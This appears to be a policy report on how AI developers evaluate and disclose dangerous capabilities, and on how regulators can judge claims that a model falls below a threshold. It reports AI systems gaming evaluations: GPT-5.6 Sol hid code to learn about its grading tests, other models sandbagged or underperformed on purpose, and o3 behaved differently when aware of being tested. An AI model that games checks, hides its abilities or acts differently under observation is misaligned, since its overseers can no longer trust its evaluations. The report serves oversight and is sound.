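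Developers often run each question several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each question before calculating the standard error. In his example, where the questions are evenly spread from easy to hard, four attempts at each question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by half. Even unlimited attempts would cut it by only two-thirds, because repetition doesn't remove the variance that comes from which questions are in the test.

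A model that fails ten tasks ten times each has reliably failed ten tasks, not 100, and its true success rate on similar tasks could still be near 26%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A regulator nearly always needs the second figure, because attackers won't limit themselves to tasks from the test.

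Attackers can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries. OpenAI points out in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that a low success rate can still matter if an attacker has the resources to keep trying. This matters more for cyberattacks, where a failed attempt may take little time or money and success is easy to recognise, than for laboratory work, where each failure can waste days. A threshold should therefore specify whether it applies to the average attempt or to the best of some number of attempts.

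### How scoring choices move a result

Two evaluators can score the same runs of a model very differently. The clearest example comes from METR, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR gives the model more than a hundred software tasks, usually six times each, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%.

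In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with that harness. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

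| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. If a regulator had set a threshold of 24 hours, Sol would have scored below it under the standard method and above it under the other two. Even the standard method's interval extends well past 24 hours. METR still judged Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

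None of the three treatments is clearly right. If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes that the model couldn't have completed the task honestly, which nobody observed. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model for a shortcut that might not exist outside the test. The best choice also depends on which danger the test is meant to measure. In a test of hacking ability, finding an unintended way in may be the skill the regulator is worried about.

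Human review can change a score just as much. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in the tasks in some of its successful runs, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A regulator with an 8-hour threshold would have reached opposite conclusions before and after the review. The lower figure may well be the better one, but a developer that reports it should also report the original and identify the reclassified runs.

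### Broken tasks

A model can also fail because the task is broken. OpenAI's 2026 audits of two popular coding benchmarks show how common this is. Neither benchmark directly tests a dangerous ability, but OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous coding as part of its safety framework.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In one, many correct solutions failed because the grading tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. Engineers had screened all 500 problems for this sort of flaw two years earlier.

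OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. An automated process with some human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers identified 249.

Suppose 30% of a test's tasks are faulty and mark every correct answer wrong. A model that can solve 60% of the sound tasks will score only 42%. On a test of 200 questions, the upper confidence limit on that score is about 48%, so the model would be judged to fall below a 50% threshold even though its real ability is above it. A longer test with the same share of faulty tasks would make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer. If the threshold were 75%, no model could reach it, because the highest possible score is 70%.

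Some flaws raise scores instead. Weak grading tests in SWE-Bench Pro let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested on SWE-bench Verified could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. For a below-threshold claim, inflated scores are the safer error because they make the model look more dangerous. But a regulator can't assume that errors that raise scores cancel out those that lower them.

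A developer that hopes for a low score has a reason to check successes for cheating more thoroughly than it checks failures for broken tasks, because the first check can only lower the score and the second can only raise it. A regulator could require the same scrutiny of both. This need not take much work, since a score of 40% on a 50-question test leaves only 30 failures to read.

### Whether the test stands for the danger

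Even a precise score on sound tasks may be weak evidence of the danger. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but doesn't show that it can reason like a graduate scientist in general.

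Salaudeen and colleagues were mainly worried about companies that exaggerate what their models can do. A below-threshold claim can instead understate what a model can do, as when a developer concludes that a model can't help someone make a weapon because it did badly on a set of questions. To test that inference directly, researchers would have to give people the model and see what they can do with it.

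*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this sort. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One had ordinary internet access, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no human guidance and chose their own materials.

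The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through the steps of most tasks. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

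This result does not prove that the models gave no dangerous help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the main outcome, the interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, so a regulator should look at the upper limit here too.

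The models are also old. Participants mostly worked with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Even the newest model, which arrived late in the trial, came out more than a year before GPT-6 Astra. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

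The trial is still good evidence that a model can score high on a written test without being able to turn a novice into a competent virologist. The researchers chose these models partly for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, and leading models were already outperforming experts on some of them. Yet novices with access to the models struggled in the laboratory, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

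A below-threshold claim assumes that a model with a low score can't give dangerous help. The trial didn't test this, because none of its groups used a weak model. If written knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for dangerous help, question-and-answer tests will tend to overstate the danger, and a low score is reassuring. But a model might help in ways the questions don't cover, such as by encouraging people to start tasks they would otherwise have avoided. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions.

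### Where to put the line, and how far below it to stay

Developers often set thresholds by asking experts, as OpenAI did when it surveyed 14 of them for its new Critical-level tests. The novice trial gives some idea of how far off such judgements can be. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In the trial, AI had no detectable effect on the success rate. These predictions erred on the side of caution, but experts could underestimate the next model's effect.

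A developer can also tie a threshold to measured results. It can test people who have the dangerous skill and record their scores, or measure how much a model helps real users and record that model's score on the same test. The novice trial provides a rough reference point of the second kind. Its models probably made novices less than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, so a new model with similar scores might give similar help. That assumes users haven't become better at working with AI since the trial, though they probably have.

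Measurement can't settle how much help is too much, because that depends on how much risk the public should accept. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as a meaningful improvement for a novice. This is a good reason for the regulator to set the level. Developers could then propose a test score to represent that level and defend their choice. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly recommend that developers explain, before deployment in critical uses such as healthcare, why their tests are valid evidence for their claims.

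Thresholds sometimes need to change, and the trial shows a reasonable way to do this. The researchers lowered the amount of virus that participants had to produce, because the original target was unrealistic with the materials provided. They made the change after the experiment but before they knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have picked a number to favour either group. A developer could likewise fix its threshold before anyone sees the new model's score.

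A regulator also has to decide how far below the threshold a model should score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", so the regulator may have to write its own rule. A simple one is to require the upper confidence limit, rather than the score, to be below the threshold. The table shows what this would mean for a threshold of 50%:

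| Number of questions | Highest passing score | Highest passing score if 10% of tasks are broken | Chance that a safe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 32% | 34% |
| 200 | 43.5% | 38.5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 42.3% | Over 99% |

The last column assumes that every task is sound and that the safe model's true success rate is 40%. With 50 questions, the rule would reject two-thirds of such models. That is harsh, but the developer can fix it with a longer test and would have a strong incentive to do so.

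The rule also makes a favourable result much more informative. Suppose a regulator is trying to distinguish this safe model from a dangerous one whose true rate is exactly 50%. If the regulator accepts any score below the threshold, a pass divides the odds of danger by about 2, whether the test has 50 questions or 200. If the regulator requires the upper limit to be below the threshold, a pass divides them by about 10 with 50 questions and about 22 with 200. A longer test does little to catch a model exactly at the threshold unless the regulator also requires a margin.

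This margin covers only sampling error and a known share of broken tasks. A regulator might widen it when the scoring is disputed, or require the model to score below the threshold under every reasonable scoring method. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail that requirement at a threshold of 24 hours. A wider margin does not help if the test is unrelated to the danger.

The margin below the line can also disappear quickly from one model to the next. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about seven points a month. At that rate, a developer whose model was ten points below the line could have one above it within two months. A regulator could therefore require a new test of any successor or major upgrade whenever the last model came within a set distance of the line.

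## Whether the test drew out what the model can do

A model can score well below the danger threshold because its testers did too little to help it. They may have stopped it too early, given it one attempt where an attacker would make twenty, or withheld a tool it needed. In the earlier worked example, weak elicitation like this was the most likely way for a dangerous model to get a favourable report.

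A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a model that fails might succeed under different conditions. A test score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, while a claim that the model is below a capability threshold requires an upper bound. More effort can't establish that upper bound, but the harder a developer has tried and failed to get better results from the model, the less likely it is that an attacker would do much better.

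### Computing budget

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the number a model can use on each task. A model that hits the cap fails, even if it was about to finish. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

The token budget matters a lot in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack in many steps. According to OpenAI, performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it was still rising at the highest budget. One range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a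 budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could.

The effect also appears on shorter hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with the security company Irregular, in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the gains were perfectly steady, this model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens and pass 20% at about 14 million. If the danger threshold were 20%, the developer could honestly report a score above or below it, depending on the token budget used.

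Token caps understate a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones most like a real attack. AISI estimates that current frontier models can complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours on a budget of 50 million. The trend in task length over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A regulator that tracks progress using tests with small token budgets will be late to notice that the next model might reach a dangerous-capability threshold.

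Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and compared the usual published budget with a larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
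| TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. Within cybersecurity, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that more computing raised scores on an offensive benchmark but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents eventually stop improving, and that more computing beyond that point often makes them worse. So a developer may be right that a small amount of computing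 was enough for a particular test, but it has to try a larger amount to find out.

### Attempts and feedback

The number of attempts can also move a score across a threshold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model it released in April 2026, includes AISI's results on expert-level hacking tasks. The model succeeded on 66.7% of single attempts, and it solved 90.5% of the tasks when given five attempts at each. Both figures have margins of error of more than ten percentage points, but if the threshold were 80%, the developer's choice of which figure to use would decide whether the model crossed it.

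OpenAI used different scoring rules for different tests in the same system card. For professional hacking competitions, it measured whether the model solved a challenge within 12 attempts. For attacks on web applications, it used the success rate of single attempts to measure how consistent the model was. Either rule can be sensible, but a regulator has to know which one the developer used.

Telling a model whether each answer was right can also raise its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers, sometimes with this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. On the mathematics and terminal benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

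A test should give the model about as much feedback as an attacker would get. Telling the model whether an exploit has worked is therefore realistic, but instantly correcting its laboratory advice would probably overstate the danger.

### Tools, harness and prompts

Some models fail a test because they lack a tool. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, accuracy on one group of questions rose from near zero to about two-thirds when the same models could use tools to search the evidence. The benchmark doesn't test dangerous abilities, but a biology test without web search or a programming environment could similarly understate what a model can do.

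The harness determines how a model uses its tools and what information it keeps during a session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more. Some harnesses therefore use compaction, which condenses the earlier part of the session to keep the information the model needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges with compaction, and concluded that testing without it would understate what some models can do.

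A harness can also be poor simply because it is slow. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares OpenAI's Codex harness with another, Terminus-2, on tasks in a computer terminal. OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex under the default time limit, but most of the gap closed when they had more time. But a huge token budget may be useless if the harness doesn't keep track of what the model has already done. A developer that tests each improvement separately could find that none makes much difference and miss a large gain from combining two.

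OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once as a baseline, because users are likely to rely on that interface. It accepts that using one standard harness for every model allows fair comparisons, but warns that such a harness can leave out features a particular model needs. A regulator should therefore be wary when a developer supports a below-threshold claim with a score from a test designed to rank models.

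Improving the prompt is the easiest way to draw out more of what a model can do. A vague prompt can leave unclear what counts as a complete answer, and a short one can omit background that any serious attacker would supply. Testers can fix much of this by reading the model's failed attempts and rewriting the prompt, but they have less reason to do so when they are hoping for a low score.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

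Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, in this case on examples of the tested task. It can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. Whether a developer should include it in testing depends partly on who could get hold of the model. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) are public, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights. A developer that keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning service can fairly argue for leaving fine-tuning out of the assumed attack. It may still need fine-tuning to check that the model isn't hiding abilities.

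Refusals can also lower a score, as with the questions about biological weapons that GPT-6 Astra refused to answer. A model can still refuse when its external filters are off. According to OpenAI's system card, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off, but the model refused so often on one set of biology tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. OpenAI gave AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation versions of the model that refused less.

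Testers need a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, because attackers can get round refusals. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a single technique that made GPT-5.5 comply with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. A developer can argue that its safeguards will hold, but it should make that argument separately from its capability results. If it counts refusals as inability, its safeguards make the model look incapable, and the regulator may conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary.

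### Experiments with planted abilities

Testers can't normally tell how much of a model's ability they have missed, because they don't know its true ability. Researchers solve this by hiding a known ability in a model and measuring how much of it each method recovers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to perform a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the whole ability without the password. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model's hidden ability is greater than that of human experts.

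Later researchers have looked for methods that don't require retraining. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) edited the internal activity of eleven locked models to match their activity when answering honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. Adding random noise to the models, as other researchers had proposed, didn't work. An edit calibrated on school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects, so testers may not always need dangerous examples.

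Le and colleagues trained a small model, using only rewards, to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. It scored 85% without such a cue and 4% with one, and their method recovered 99% of the difference. But the method failed against one type of training that hides ability more robustly, and they tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to underperform on general-knowledge questions. They then switched off the small share of internal components whose connections had changed most. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly chosen components, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. The amount recovered varied by model.

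These results probably overstate how well both methods would work in practice. The researchers could compare each model's honest behaviour with its underperformance because they had created the difference. A tester who suspects a model of underperforming doesn't know which of its answers are honest, or whether it is holding anything back.

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a more realistic exercise. One team trained models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team used ten methods to try to identify them. Methods that relied on the models' outputs had very little success. Methods that read the models' internal activity were more promising but fragile. Fine-tuning the models on examples from the test itself worked best, and a single example restored full performance in every case. However, it also raised the scores of the other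 models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

To meet the strict standard for an outright win in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the second team had to be at least 90% confident that each underperforming model was underperforming, and no more than 50% confident that any other model was. AISI notes that real underperformance may look different, and could be easier to spot if a model has to reason about when to underperform.

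When a developer claims that a model is below a capability threshold, removing underperformance is more useful than detecting it. If fine-tuning raises the score above the threshold, the regulator knows the model can exceed it, whether the model was hiding an ability or only needed more training. AISI still wants to detect underperformance, because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways. It also warns that fine-tuning may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to write a perfect example.

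A developer could hide an ability in a copy of its model, ask its usual testing team to find it, and report how much of it they recovered. This would be a positive control for elicitation, and I think a recovery rate, such as 60%, would be more informative to a regulator than any description of the team's thoroughness.

### Models that hold back on purpose

The measures above address neglect by the testers, but a model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A larger budget won't help much then, because the model can still fail on purpose. Sandbagging is most worrying when the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises a test and may behave differently as a result.

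Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, tests for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do badly. For GPT-5.5, it made a high score appear to carry a penalty, such as the removal of the model's abilities. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a third test, in which it had an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks.

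*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, to avoid losing abilities. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that also underperformed strategically.

But GPT-5.5 often seemed to know what Apollo was looking for. On the third test, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs in 52% of samples that it recognised a test of its alignment. In some, it identified the test as a sandbagging evaluation. The figure was 0% without the incentive to do badly, so the model probably recognised the test from the incentive.

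GPT-5.5 may have scored highly because it has no tendency to hide its abilities, or because it inferred that the test rewarded honesty and that the penalty wasn't real. Apollo's result is some evidence for the first explanation, since earlier models sandbagged in similar tests. But it is weaker evidence than the 99.6% score suggests, because a model that would sandbag if it believed the penalty was real might have scored the same here.

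A model can behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

Reading a model's reasoning won't catch every case in which it is aware of being evaluated. Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases with Claude Mythos Preview, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. For this reason, Apollo argues that outside evaluators should be able to inspect models' internal activity, though Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from this access.

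None of these findings shows a model hiding a dangerous ability from its developer's own tests. The o3 experiment measured misbehaviour, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test may still perform at its full ability on a biology exam. For now, I expect small budgets and poor harnesses to account for more missed ability than sandbagging. Sandbagging would be harder to correct, though, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

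### What the guidance and the EU code ask for

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators says that a claim about what a model can do needs the strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have. Evaluators should report the tokens, time, attempts and cost, and explain why the setup suits the claim. They should also report how many results were affected by refusals, and how they checked for sandbagging and evaluation awareness. If performance is still improving at the largest feasible budget, they should call the score a lower bound.

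The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a broader standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match what potential misusers could do with the model and how people are expected to use it. Apollo Research says the code also requires safety margins that allow for uncertainty in the assessment.

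Compliance with OpenAI's guidance is easier to check because the guidance specifies what evaluators should record, but the code sets a higher standard. The code's examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning, which has one of the best records in the planted-ability experiments but isn't mentioned in OpenAI's guidance. Because the code refers to the state of the art, its standard should also rise as methods improve, though a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about what the state of the art is. A regulator could enforce the code's standard and use something like OpenAI's list as the minimum evidence.

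In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight developers' published practice with the code's elicitation requirement. It found relevant information from three:

- Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported flexible computing budgets, tools, harness features, prompts revised after failures, and versions of the model that didn't refuse.
- OpenAI, for GPT-5, reported repeated attempts and tools. It also mentioned custom training, harness changes and prompting, but didn't specify which tests used them.
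- Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported tools, harnesses, prompt engineering, and between 10 and 50 attempts in cyber tests.

The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have done more than they reported, and all eight have had time to change their practice since then. But a regulator can't give a developer credit for effort it doesn't describe. The problem also persists among the leading developers. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, accepts that generous scoring rules suit decisions about risk, but criticizes frontier model cards for still omitting the token and turn limits needed to interpret the scores.

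### Evidence of adequate effort

The most useful single piece of evidence is a curve of the model's score against its token budget. Suppose the danger threshold is 50% and a model scores 36% with 25 million tokens and 40% with 50 million. On a 200-question test, 40% is far enough below the threshold to allow for sampling error. But the last doubling added 4 points, and at that rate the model would reach 50% after two and a half more doublings, at about 280 million tokens. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so if costs rose in proportion, an attempt would cost less than $60, which many attackers could afford. If the model had scored 40% at both budgets, the developer's claim that it is below the threshold would be much stronger.

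The real curve might flatten before it reaches the threshold, so the regulator shouldn't treat this projection as a measurement. The regulator can ask the developer to test at the larger budget, or to explain why no relevant attacker would spend that much. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough to show that more computing no longer helps a model complete harder tasks.

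The regulator can ask how many times the model refused, and what the score would be if every refusal counted as a success. OpenAI published that adjusted score for GPT-6 Astra. If the threshold lies between the raw score and the adjusted one, the developer should repeat the test with a version of the model that refuses less.

The developer should also show that its effort matched the resources of the attacker it has in mind. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $10 an attempt costs $200 per success, which would be cheap for a criminal gang if each success were a working break-in to a company's network. Cost per success is usually high when the budget is very small, because the model rarely succeeds, and when it is very large, because the model wastes tokens on hopeless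 attempts. A developer that reports the lowest cost per success across budgets tells the regulator roughly what an efficient attacker would pay. The developer's effort should match the attacker's skill as well as their money, since a skilled attacker may build a better harness than the developer did.

An obvious objection is that elicitation never ends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and that there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough. A regulator could therefore reject any test by saying that the developer might have tried one more prompt. Developers would then have little reason to try hard, because no amount of effort would satisfy the regulator.

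The best reply is for the developer to limit its claim. It can claim that the model stays below the threshold with a stated harness, up to 100 million tokens and 20 attempts per task, with and without fine-tuning. It doesn't have to show that nobody could ever get a dangerous performance from the model. The regulator can check the limited claim, and decide separately whether a realistic attacker would go beyond those limits. The same paper suggests judging the second question by the effort a motivated bad actor would make.

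A claim limited to a particular token budget still leaves some doubt, because someone might invent a technique next month that does more with 10 million tokens than the developer managed with 100 million. A reasonable test can also become obsolete as models improve. According to AISI, extra budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests until late 2025, when newer models began to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. As prices fall, more attackers will also be able to afford larger budgets.

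A below-threshold claim should therefore come with a retest date and a list of events that would bring that date forward, such as a much better harness, a sharp fall in the price of tokens or a new version of the model. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how quickly a negative result can become outdated. In April 2026, AISI reported that the model couldn't complete a cyber range that simulates an industrial control system. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version later became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges.

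Retesting protects the public only if the developer can still act on the result. A company can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, but it can't take back weights it has published. For a model whose weights will be published, the regulator should ask for more elicitation and a wider margin before release.

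## What the developer has to disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. An outsider can't check that claim without knowing which tests OpenAI relied on, what score would have changed its conclusion, which versions of the models it tested, and whether it published every result. A developer that discloses all of this may still be wrong, but other people might find the mistake. If the developer discloses only its conclusion, a regulator has to trust it or repeat the work.

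### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists in detail the facts a model report should contain about chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks. Its eight authors included people from METR, SecureBio and GovAI, a research group on AI policy. Three of them separately extended an older checklist and then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and had five people try a late draft on two real model reports to see whether it needed clarifying.

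The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a reader should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what score would rule it in or out, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are, who wrote the answers, and who or what marked the responses |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, prompts, tools and budget |
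| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and whether its staff disagreed |

On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and one point for also meeting all or most of a fuller one. For example, a developer meets the minimum on thresholds by stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. The fuller requirement is to give the score ranges, justify them briefly, and state whether the developer chose them before or after running the test.

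McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. This standard is strict, but when they wrote sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

A regulator shouldn't read a high STREAM score as a sign of safety, as McCaslin and colleagues warn. A developer can get full marks for clearly describing a useless test. Graders mark only the tests that appear in the report, so a developer loses no points by omitting a test. They also have to assume that what the developer wrote is true.

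### How three reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the report independently, though only one did the first grading of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements. Before finalising their grades, they sent them to the companies and considered any objections.

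None of the reports came close to meeting all the criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers about biological risks. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

The companies often left out different things. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. A company that copied the best practice from all three reports would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. (Some of the 28 are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones, which is probably why the total here is 23.)

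No company met the other seven. None published an example question or a full account of its elicitation, and none specified concrete results that would have changed its conclusion.

Some of these omissions greatly affected how capable a model appeared. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but it makes the model look much more capable than Google DeepMind's chart did.

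OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the virology test, the same as its older model o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the apparent lack of progress may have come from the format. OpenAI did state which format it had used, but most readers wouldn't have known that it mattered.

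Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no examples, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of an attack.

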